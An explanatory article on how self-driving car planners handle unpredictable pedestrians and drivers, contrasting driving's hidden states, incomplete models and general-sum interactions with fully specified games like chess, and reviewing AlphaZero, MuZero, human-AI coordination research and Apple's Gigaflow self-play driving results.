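# How self-driving cars plan around unpredictable people, and why driving is harder than chess

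## What does a self-driving car's planner decide, and what can it not know?

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. Such cars already carry passengers in several cities. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, claims in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles fully autonomously.

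The planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It produces a new trajectory many times a second, specifying a path and when the car should reach each point on it. The planner has to commit the car to a movement before anyone can be sure what nearby pedestrians and drivers will do, whereas a chess program works from complete rules and a fully visible board.

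### From sensing to steering

*Rethinking the Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning-Based Automated Driving* (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual division of automated driving into perception, prediction, planning and control.

Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of what objects are around the car, where they are and how fast they are moving. Waymo's cars use three types of sensor for this. Lidar measures distance with laser light and gives the three-dimensional shape of objects. Cameras pick up the text of signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog and dust. A detailed stored map records the parts of the street that rarely change, which leaves more computing power for everything else.

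Prediction uses that description to produce possible trajectories for the other road users, with a probability for each. Hagedorn and colleagues write this as $P(Y \mid X, I)$, the probability of future movements $Y$ given past movements $X$ and information $I$ about the scene, such as the map and the state of the traffic lights. Planning then produces a single trajectory for the car, which is awkward because the prediction may leave several futures open. Control, the last stage, converts the chosen trajectory into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

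These stages are less separate in current systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model whose final component both predicts what others will do and generates trajectories for the car, while a separate layer of software checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Some competitors rely increasingly on a single "end-to-end" network that runs from sensor data to driving decision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, defends his company's design against this approach, objecting that even the best AI models make things up and that a moving car can't reload and try again. Both kinds of system must still detect what is around the car, predict in some way what will happen next and choose a movement, even if nobody can identify which part of the network does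 each.

The whole cycle has to repeat quickly because the car keeps moving while the computer works. At 40 miles per hour, every 100 milliseconds of delay adds 1.79 metres to the distance a car travels before reacting, according to *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025). On a test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, He and Shi measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision. At that speed, the car travels more than nine metres in that time. Most of the delay (369 milliseconds) came from passing messages between programs rather than from reasoning about traffic, and a leaner way of sharing data cut the total to 290 milliseconds.

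Not every stage needs to run at the same rate. *Beyond Planning* (2026) reports simulations that allowed 50 milliseconds per cycle, or twenty cycles a second. When perception slowed to five updates a second and the software held each command until the next update, the driving got much worse. When a fast component recalculated the commands between updates, the driving score hardly changed. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), the controller on a real vehicle corrected its course every 10 milliseconds using the newest available plan, although one of the large models tested, DriveVA, typically took 1.5 seconds to turn a camera image into a plan and missed its deadline every time.

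The car therefore follows only the first fraction of a second of each planned trajectory before it checks its surroundings again and replaces the rest. This makes planning much more forgiving, because the car can often wait to see what a pedestrian does before committing to a response, as long as it still has room to stop.

### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a van is parked at the side of a street and a woman is waiting at the kerb beside it. A self-driving car approaches the van from behind, followed closely by a car with a human driver. The self-driving car's planner can keep its speed, slow gently, brake hard or steer further out into the road.

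The standard vocabulary for this kind of problem comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets it out for a robot lost in an office building, and it applies fairly easily to driving.

- The **state** is everything about the scene that bears on what happens next: the positions and speeds of both cars and the woman, but also what she intends to do and whether anyone is standing behind the van.
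- An **action** is what the car does in the next instant, such as a certain amount of braking or steering.
- The **transition model** gives the probability of each possible next state, once the present state and the car's action are fixed. Kaelbling and colleagues write it $T(s, a, s')$.
- A **policy** is a rule that gives an action for every situation. It contains more than a trajectory does, because it also covers what the car should do if the woman steps out and what it should do if she stays put.
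- An **observation** is what the sensors deliver, which is always less than the state.

Because the state is partly hidden, the planner works from a **belief**, a probability distribution over the states the car might be in. Software updates the belief after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum uses the transition model to predict the new state from the old belief $b$. The factor $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability of receiving this observation if the new state were $s'$, so states that fit the sensor readings get more weight. The denominator makes the probabilities add to one.

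Suppose the planner starts with a probability of 0.3 that the woman means to cross, and she then leans forward. If 60% of people who mean to cross lean forward at such a moment, and only 10% of the others do, the probability that she means to cross rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 0.72.

A planner has to account for how uncertain it is. Acting only on the most probable state would be simpler, but Kaelbling and colleagues reject this as insufficient in general. If the probability that the woman at the kerb steps out is 0.3, she will most probably stay where she is, but no sensible driver would pass her at full speed with that much risk of hitting her. Accounting for uncertainty also gives some actions a second use. Steering further out moves the car away from the woman and opens up the view behind the van.

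### What the sensors cannot show

The simplest example of what a planner cannot know is whether a pedestrian is hidden behind an obstacle ahead. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) models this with a hidden variable that is 1 if the pedestrian exists and 0 if not. The software represents its belief as a large collection of weighted guesses. In each guess that includes a pedestrian, the imagined pedestrian tends to walk out into view. The sensors then detect nobody, so the software discards the guess, and it soon treats the space behind the obstacle as empty even though no sensor has looked there. Chen and colleagues fix this by putting the imagined pedestrian back at the starting point for as long as that spot stays out of view, so that detecting nobody counts as evidence of absence only once the car can see the spot.

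The car can see the woman at the kerb but not what she intends to do. *PORCA* (2018), a planning system for driving among many pedestrians, represents a person's intention as a destination, adds a "stop" intention for people standing still, and infers the intention from the person's movement so far. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes a model that instead uses character types, with each pedestrian either "reckless" or "cautious". These are modelling choices, and a real person may not have decided what to do yet.

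The planner also cannot be sure whether a pedestrian is paying attention, because the available evidence is indirect. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) lists whether other road users are attentive or distracted among the things a car has to account for. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) names head direction, movement towards the road, eye contact and hand gestures as cues, but a pedestrian whose head points towards the car may well be looking at the bus behind it.

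The hardest thing to predict is how the pedestrian will respond to the car itself. Crosato and colleagues report evidence that pedestrians judge a gap more by distance than by the time until the car arrives, so more people cross in front of a faster car even when the gap in seconds is the same. A three-second gap is about 34 metres at 25 miles per hour and about 54 metres at 40. The longer distance looks more inviting but gives her no more time. People also start crossing sooner when a car slows early and gently, while harsh braking tends to make them draw back. What she does next therefore depends partly on a decision the planner has yet to make. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that software cannot capture this if it finishes predicting before it starts planning, because its forecast can't change in response to the plan.

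The driver behind is also unpredictable. If the car brakes hard for a woman who was never going to cross, that driver may hit it from behind, so stopping in every uncertain situation is risky too.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The designers knew about the hidden facts described so far and included them in the model, but the planner can also lack facts that the model doesn't include at all.

With an **uncertain outcome**, the model contains the event and gives it a sound probability, but nobody can tell what will happen this time. The woman may step out or stay. Beliefs and transition models were built to handle this kind of ignorance, and Kaelbling and colleagues state that their method starts from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics".

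**A model can include an event but misjudge how often it happens.** Perhaps the 10% in the example above should have been 40%, because this kerb is next to a bus stop and people often lean out to look for the bus. The same calculation then gives 0.39 instead of 0.72. The arithmetic is correct both times, and the result doesn't show which probability was right. Learned predictors are prone to a version of this error, since Cooke and colleagues note that the probabilities an ordinary neural network gives in a single pass tend to be overconfident.

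If a planner's model leaves out an event, it cannot assign that event a probability. For example, the model of Chen and colleagues has one possible pedestrian, who moves at right angles to the lane, and an obstacle that never moves. If the parked van pulls out, or a second person follows the first, no state in that model matches the street. Such an event is an unanticipated situation, meaning one that the designers did not foresee or that the car's models cannot represent.

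This scheme cuts across the more common division of uncertainty into aleatoric, which is randomness in the world, and epistemic, which is lack of knowledge. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) classes a pedestrian hidden by a vehicle as epistemic uncertainty, because she is either there or not and a better view would settle it. What an undecided person does next is normally aleatoric. The planner can hold both in one belief, since it treats both as uncertain outcomes. A wrong probability mixes the two kinds, because it is a lack of knowledge about the randomness itself. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) illustrates this mixture with a system whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within some range.

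Even the line between randomness and ignorance depends on the model. Cooke and colleagues treat the variability of human behaviour as something more data cannot reduce. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, more carefully call such uncertainty irreducible only for a given choice of model, which seems the better view. A model that tracks only the woman's position will treat her stepping out as chance, but one that also tracks her head and feet can partly predict it.

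*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) holds that distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty is not crucial, because both can go into the same estimate of risk. This is reasonable for uncertain outcomes, and for wrong probabilities if somebody has measured how wrong they might be. It fails for events missing from the model, because the estimate doesn't include them. Gansch and Adee, who work at the car supplier Bosch, therefore add a third category, ontological uncertainty, for relevant things that a model leaves out entirely.

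Gansch and Adee illustrate this with a camera system built to recognise only cars and pedestrians. In their made-up figures, one object in ten is something else, and the system reports "none" for such an object with probability 0.7. These misses make up 7% of all encounters. Cars and pedestrians account for nine tenths of encounters, yet the system reports "none" for them in only about 4%. The remedies differ too, because more observations will make a probability more precise, but somebody has to notice that a category is missing before they can add it. Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary is blurry in practice, and suggest surprise as a rough test.

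### Operating limits and changing streets

Keeping a self-driving car out of places where surprises are common can reduce the number it meets. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated car is designed to drive, a definition that BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the engineering standard SAE J3016. It can restrict the area, type of road, weather, time of day or speed. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle limited to a defined area, daylight and speeds of no more than 25 miles per hour. According to guidance from the University of York, the car must detect when the conditions no longer hold and then either hand control to a human driver or reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.

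Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a prediction model trained in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left, and used in the Netherlands, where they drive on the right. Roadworks, wildlife and a change in the weather can cause smaller shifts.

A move to the Netherlands would take the car outside its operational design domain, because a list of permitted conditions can easily specify a country. Much of what matters about people is harder to list. If a school opens next to the parked van, children will step off that kerb far more often than the training data would suggest, but the car will still be in its permitted area, in daylight, below 25 miles per hour.

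## What makes chess fully specified, and what does driving lack?

The rules of chess settle in advance everything that can happen in a game, so a chess program never has to cope with anything like a new school opening beside the van. Chess is a fully specified environment, which means anyone can write down its states, permitted actions, transition model and goal completely before play starts.

- The **state** is the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is and a little history, such as how often the position has already occurred.
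- The **actions** are the legal moves in that state.
- The **transition model** $T(s, a, s')$ equals 1 for exactly one next state and 0 for all others, since a given move always has the same effect.
- The **payoff** comes only at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One player's gain is always the other's equal loss, which makes chess a zero-sum game.

Both chess players can see the full state of the game, so a chess program doesn't have to estimate it. Only the opponent's next move is uncertain, and the program can use the rules to list every possible move.

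### How AlphaZero uses the rules

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no advice on strategy. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, along with a value $v$ that estimates the final result. A search then uses the network to look ahead. During training the program repeated these steps 800 times for every move:

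1. From the present position, pick a move that looks promising or that the search has neglected so far.
2. Apply the rules to get the exact position that follows. Keep picking moves, for both sides, until the search reaches a position it has not examined.
3. Ask the network for the value of that position. If the game is over there, take the score from the rules instead.
4. Add the result to the running average of every move along the path.

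Step 1 needs a way of trading promise against neglect. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a successor to AlphaZero with a very similar search, which picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a number that starts near 1.25 and grows very slowly. Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times. One move has $Q = 0.2$, $P = 0.1$ and $N = 40$, and scores about 0.23. Another has $Q = 0.1$, $P = 0.3$ and $N = 10$, and scores about 0.44. The search tries the second move next, even though its average result so far is worse.

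AlphaZero learned by self-play, which means that it played both sides of every training game. After each game the software adjusted the network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the predicted value $v$ with the actual result $z$. The second pulls the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities the search found by looking ahead, and the last keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. This $c$ is a different constant from the earlier one. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better targets to learn from.

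AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours of training. After about four hours it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program at the time, and it later played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Looking ahead in chess depends on exact rules. A program can calculate the position after twenty moves as accurately as the position after one, so only its neural network's evaluation of the final position can be wrong. A driving planner has no exact rules for how people will respond, so it has to guess their response in each second it simulates, and each guess builds on the one before.

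### Chess and driving compared

| Property | Chess | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| State | Both players see all of it | Intentions, and whatever is behind the van, stay hidden |
| Rules | Each legal move has one known result | Nobody has a complete transition model of people |
| Turns | Players alternate | Everyone moves at once |
| Agents | Two | A changing number, some out of sight |
| Interests | Exactly opposed | Partly shared, partly in conflict |
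| Goal | Win, or failing that draw | Safety, progress, comfort and legality, with no agreed weights |
| Time to think | The position waits | The street changes during the calculation |
| Cost of an error | A lost game | Possibly a death |
| Possible events | A closed list | A list that nobody can finish |

In training, AlphaZero ran its 800 simulations in about 40 milliseconds, which would fit inside the 50-millisecond planning cycle described earlier. Raw speed is therefore not the obstacle, although AlphaZero ran on specialised chips that a car may not have. The bigger difficulty is that traffic keeps moving while the car calculates, whereas a chess position stays the same.

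Planning is simpler in chess because the players' interests are directly opposed. A chess program can assume that its opponent will make the move that is worst for the program, and if the opponent plays a weaker move, the result is at least as good as the program calculated. A car that assumed the worst of everybody could never pass a pedestrian waiting to cross, since she could always jump in front of it. But she wants to avoid a collision at least as much as the passenger does. Their interests conflict only over who goes first, and both lose if neither gives way. The encounter is therefore a general-sum game, in which the players' interests can partly agree, so the worst case is a poor forecast of what the pedestrian will do.

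The goal is also harder to state. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) compares instructing a self-driving car to wording a wish for a genie: deliver the passenger promptly to the right place, obey all laws and give human life its proper weight in dangerous and uncertain situations. A computer can't maximise "proper weight" until somebody turns it into a number. Setting that number too low makes the car dangerous, but a car that gives human life too much weight will hardly move.

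Having many agents mostly makes the problem bigger, but game programs handle large problems very well. Five road users with four plausible manoeuvres each produce 1,024 combinations to consider for a single moment.

### Why size is not the reason

Chess has about $10^{47}$ states, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). The true figure is uncertain. The computer scientist John Tromp said in Vice's *After 2500 Years a Chinese Gaming Mystery Is Solved* that he hoped to place the number of legal positions between $10^{44}$ and $10^{45}$.

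Go, an East Asian board game played with black and white stones, has far more positions than chess. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, count about $10^{170}$ legal positions on the standard 19-by-19 board. Yet one rule determines whether a position is legal: every connected group of stones must have an empty point next to it. The same rule allows 57 of the 81 possible arrangements on a two-by-two board and just over 1% of those on the full board.

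AlphaZero learned both chess and Go. Silver and colleagues trained it for the same number of steps on each game, which took nine hours for chess and 34 for Go. Go has more than $10^{120}$ times as many positions as chess, but AlphaZero uses the rules to generate only the few it needs, and its network evaluates unfamiliar positions using what it has learned from similar ones.

A tiny model can still be incomplete, like the earlier one of a hidden pedestrian, which had no state for the van pulling out.

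### Poker, StarCraft II and Diplomacy

Other games drop some of the convenient properties of chess, so they give some idea of which ones matter.

Poker players can't see each other's cards. In January 2017, Libratus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em against four professionals and finished $1.7 million ahead after 20 days, Quanta Magazine reports. But much less is hidden in poker than on a street. Before any shared cards appear, an opponent's two cards must be one of 1,225 possible pairs, and a program can give each pair a probability, while nobody has a comparable list of what a pedestrian might be thinking.

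In StarCraft II, a video game about building armies, players act simultaneously in real time, make thousands of moves and see only the areas near their own soldiers and buildings. Top human players could still beat every program in February 2018, but in 2019 Vinyals and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a program had reached grandmaster level. The game is still fully specified, because its software determines exactly how fast each unit moves and how much damage it does.

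The board game Diplomacy adds human partners. Seven players negotiate alliances, write their orders in secret and then reveal them all at once. Two players can gain together at a third's expense, so a player has to judge whether an ally will keep a promise. This makes Diplomacy closer than chess to two drivers working out who will go first at a narrow gap. But an ally who lies about where an army will go still has to pick from a short list of orders, and the rules fix the outcome of every combination of orders.

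These games weaken the idea that hidden information or simultaneous movement alone keeps computers from mastering driving. They don't prove that the closed list of events explains the whole difference, because driving also lacks most of the other properties, and mistakes on the road can kill people. The effect of complete rules is also hard to separate from the effect of easy practice, because complete rules let a computer run the game exactly, and a program can then lose millions of times without physical harm. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the successes all came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world".

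### MuZero: learning without the rules

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, is the best objection to this argument. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it no rules to plan with, and it still matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games.

MuZero replaces the rules with three learned functions. The first turns the current position into a set of numbers, called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third estimates which moves are good and the likely result from a hidden state. MuZero then searches much as AlphaZero does, but through hidden states instead of real positions. A hidden state doesn't have to resemble a chessboard, as long as the predictions are accurate. In Go, planning with this learned model worked as well as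 planning with a perfect simulator, even when MuZero searched for ten seconds per move after training on searches of a tenth of a second.

So an engineer doesn't have to write the rules down, but MuZero's setting still fixed a great deal. Its training games ran in software that enforced the true rules, returned the real next position after every move and reported the result. The software also supplied the legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions MuZero simulated. The learned model was deterministic, so it predicted a single next state for each move. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games such as poker. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, a later paper cited in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), extended the approach to chance events.

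MuZero also needed 20 billion frames of practice for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Even then, extra look-ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari. Streets are far messier than Atari games, so a learned model of driving may be even less accurate.

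MuZero has no list of legal moves inside its search. Instead, the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. This is safe in chess, because a type of move that hasn't occurred in millions of games is almost certainly illegal. But an event on a street may be missing from the training data just because it is rare. The data might not include a child on a skateboard holding on to the back of a bus, for example, but no rule prevents it from happening.

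MuZero therefore shows that a program can discover fixed rules if it can sample them as often as needed, but not that it can discover rules that change or plan for events that its practice environment never produces.

### Small worlds and missing oars

The statistician Leonard Savage drew a related distinction in 1954. His theory of rational choice was based on probabilities and preferences, but he thought it valid only in what he called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the idea with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, meaning that you can decide in advance what to do in every state that could arise. In a large world there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them, so some decisions have to wait.

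Chess is an awkward case for this distinction. In a passage that Savage's son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage wrote that neither planning a picnic nor playing chess by this principle is within our power. With chess, everyone knows what a complete plan would have to cover, but there is too much of it. With a picnic, nobody can list everything the plan should cover, which includes rain and wasps but perhaps also a film crew that has closed the park. A faster computer helps with chess, and AlphaZero gets by on a well-chosen sample of the possibilities, but extra speed would not add the film crew to the picnic plan.

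Driving is more like the picnic in this respect. Savage could offer no general rule for choosing a small world and left it to judgement and experience. Engineers use the same judgement when they decide what to include in a planner's model.

John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives a reason to doubt that any such model can be complete. McCarthy, a computer scientist who wanted programs to reason with common sense, asked what a program must know before it can conclude that a rowboat will get someone across a river. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. However many conditions the programmer adds, somebody can always think of another. This difficulty is called the qualification problem, and it means that no finite list covers everything that could defeat a plan.

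McCarthy illustrates incomplete specification with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The usual solution describes each state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats still on the starting bank, which allows at most 32 states. McCarthy then imagines a solver who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. If you rule out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and later objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. Go is fully specified despite its $10^{170}$ positions because its rules define every legal move, whereas the puzzle's wording leaves these other possibilities open.

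People deal with this by assuming that nothing will stop the boat except obstacles they have some reason to believe in, and they change their minds if they learn of a leak. In his paper, McCarthy expresses this habit in formal logic and calls it circumscription. He notes that the assumption is safe in a puzzle, where everyone accepts that there are no extra objects, but is only a guess beside a real river. A planner relies on the same guess when it treats the objects in its model as the only ones that matter.

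In McCarthy's view, probabilities don't solve the problem because people settle on the normal interpretation before they have even thought of bridges and monsters. There is then no set of outcomes to divide the probability among. Reserving some probability, say 1%, for "something else" might usefully make the car more cautious, but the planner still can't work out which action would help, because it has no transition model for "something else".

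### Does traffic law supply the missing rules?

Traffic law makes some driving more like a game. At a junction with working lights, everyone knows whose turn it is. Lane markings and priority rules make many manoeuvres unlikely, so road users are much easier to predict.

Philosophers call the rules of chess constitutive because they define what counts as a move, so a player who slides a rook diagonally has not made a chess move. Traffic law is regulative, meaning that it sets standards for actions people can physically take whether or not they are legal. A driver who runs a red light is still in the middle of the junction. The law can help decide who was at fault afterwards, but it is not a transition model, which would describe how the situation on the road can change from one moment to the next.

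Traffic law also doesn't fully specify what the car should do. Traffic lights may fail, or a police officer may wave cars through a red light. The duty to drive with reasonable care depends on the circumstances, so nobody can convert it into a list of legal moves.

Treating the law like the rules of chess would make a car more dangerous. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest, which loses nothing because those moves can't happen. If a planner did the same for a pedestrian who has a red light, its transition model would give her stepping into the road a probability of zero. The belief formula from the previous section multiplies that zero by the likelihood of what the cameras observe, so the planner's belief that she was in the road would stay at zero even if the cameras showed her walking out in front of the car.

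## Can a car learn to drive among people by practising against itself?

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and driving software could in principle learn the same way. Simulated practice is cheap and injures nobody, and a program that practises with copies of itself always meets drivers at its own skill level.

A car trained like this would still have to drive among people it had never practised with. AlphaZero didn't practise with people either, but chess is a two-player zero-sum game, and in such games a perfect player doesn't need to know anything about its opponent.

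### The guarantee in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, if player 1 follows policy $x$ and player 2 follows policy $y$, player 1's average payoff is $u(x, y)$ and player 2's is $-u(x, y)$. A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with a finite number of options has an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, as long as the players may choose between their options at random. Player 1's average payoff at this equilibrium, $v = u(x^*, y^*)$, is called the value of the game.

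The guarantee follows in two steps:

1. Player 2 can't gain by switching from $y^*$ to any other policy $y$, so $-u(x^*, y) \le -u(x^*, y^*)$.
2. Multiplying both sides by −1 gives $u(x^*, y) \ge v$ for every $y$.

A player who keeps to $x^*$ therefore averages at least $v$ against a champion, a beginner or somebody who moves at random. An opponent's surprising mistake may raise that average but can't bring it below $v$. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium policy is to play each option a third of the time. This averages zero against anyone, so no opponent can exploit it, but it also fails to exploit an opponent who always plays rock.

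In a zero-sum game, it also doesn't matter which equilibrium a player has learned. If $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are both equilibria, $x_1$ secures the game's value against $y_2$ just as it does against $y_1$. So when two such players meet, neither is worse off for having trained separately.

### A crossing game

Now suppose a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing point together, and each must either go or yield. The payoffs below are made up. The car's payoff comes first in each cell.

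| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| **Car yields** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

This game has two equilibria in which neither side chooses at random. In one, the car goes and the pedestrian yields, and in the other, the pedestrian goes and the car yields. Each is stable because if only one of them switched, they would either collide or both stand still.

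The guarantee fails at its second step. In the equilibrium where the car goes, if the pedestrian steps out anyway, her payoff drops from 0 to −100. In a zero-sum game her loss would be the car's gain, but here the car's payoff also drops, from 1 to −100.

The outcome now depends on which equilibrium each side has learned. If the car comes from a place where cars go first and the pedestrian from a place where pedestrians do, both go and they collide. If each comes from a place where the other goes first, both wait. In both cases, each side follows a good equilibrium policy, but the two policies come from different equilibria.

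In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If the pedestrian goes with probability $q$, the car averages $-100q + (1-q) = 1 - 101q$ by going and $-(1-q) = q - 1$ by yielding. These are equal when $q = 1/51$, and by symmetry the car also goes with probability 1/51. Two players who follow this equilibrium both yield in 96% of encounters and collide in about one in 2,600. Each averages about −0.98, which is worse than always letting the other go first.

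With these payoffs, the car should go only if the probability that the pedestrian goes is below 1/51, or about 2%.

The car can still guarantee itself a minimum average payoff by preparing for the worst case. If it goes with probability $p$, it averages $-100p$ against a pedestrian who always goes and $2p - 1$ against one who always yields. The lower of these two numbers is highest when they are equal, at $p = 1/102$. The car then yields about 99% of the time and averages about −0.98 whatever the pedestrian does. This is barely better than the −1 it could guarantee by always yielding, and the car drives over-cautiously, which designers try to avoid.

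Real crossings are more forgiving than this game, because people can step back and cars can brake. But a program can't work out from the payoffs which convention the local people follow. Copies of a program that practise together can settle on either convention and do equally well.

### Cooking with strangers

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this problem in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about cooks in a cramped kitchen. Two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and plate and serve it. Both get the same points for every soup, so they have no conflict of interest and only have to coordinate.

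The researchers trained some programs by self-play. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and divided the recordings into two sets. They used one set to train a network to imitate human players, and trained other programs alongside it. They used the other set to make a second imitation for testing. The self-play programs scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with this test partner, and they struggled to do even as well as a program that simply imitated people. The programs trained alongside the first imitation did much better.

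Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of program. The programs trained alongside a human imitation scored higher than the self-play programs in three kitchens and about level with the best of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the real people worked out the self-play programs' habits and adapted to them.

One kitchen was laid out as a ring. For any given part of the job, the self-play programs usually relied on everyone moving in one particular direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference, so the programs kept bumping into them until the human gave way. This is like the crossing game, except that a collision only loses a few points. Pedestrians can't be expected to learn a car's habits by colliding with it.

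The result may instead be due to variety, because an imitation of a human acts more erratically than a trained program and so exposes a program practising with it to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but accepted that self-play across enough different situations might recover most of the lost performance. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) gives this idea some support. It describes a program that trained with varied partners and kitchens and scored higher than earlier methods when paired with imitations of human players in the original five kitchens.

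### Gigaflow: 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

The best evidence that self-play can work for driving comes from training with variety on a huge scale. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. In one training run, the simulated road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on eight graphics processors. The training used no recordings of human driving.

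Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users, all controlled by a single neural network. The network earns rewards for reaching destinations and keeping to its lane, and loses points for collisions, running red lights and rough driving. The simulator gives each road user its own random weights for these rewards and penalties, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. When controlling a road user, the network receives that user's weights and destination but not anyone else's. The simulator also causes up to 5% of road users to be occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% to brake sharply for no reason.

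The crossing game shows how this differs from practising with identical copies. If everyone else reliably yields, the best response is to go, but if more than one in 51 drivers go regardless and the car can't tell which ones, it should yield. A population of unpredictable drivers therefore stops the program from relying on any single convention, without requiring any data about people.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the trained program on three public driving tests without adapting it to any of them. It beat the best earlier program on each.

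| Test | Who else was on the road | Gigaflow | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | Cars that react according to fixed rules, and pedestrians whom the test sends into the road | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Cars that follow their lane and keep a gap, and pedestrians who replay recorded movements | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Cars that follow recorded drivers' paths and keep a gap | 99.16 | 94.3 |

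Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the formula for the Waymax score themselves, because Waymax has no overall score. The other two tests are independent of the team.

These results are impressive for a program that had never encountered human driving, and some came from real street layouts it hadn't trained on. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' description of it as driving "amidst recorded human drivers" can mislead, because the recordings supplied only starting positions and some of the paths. Most of the other cars responded to the program, but only by simple rules, such as slowing down when the gap ahead got too small. The nuPlan pedestrians didn't respond at all. Nobody in any of the tests could hesitate, wave the car through or change their mind because of what it did.

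Pedestrians who don't react can also make a program look worse than it is. The program had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. In four of them, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was standing still or trying to avoid them. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the program's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the program's car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

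In the paper's simulation, the program drove more than three million kilometres on average between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with American drivers, who average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. However, every road user in the simulation was a copy of the same program, set to put safety first, and the researchers had removed most of the random disturbances used in training. Copies share a convention, so they would rarely collide even if no human followed it. The figure therefore measures how consistent the program is with itself rather than how it would do among people.

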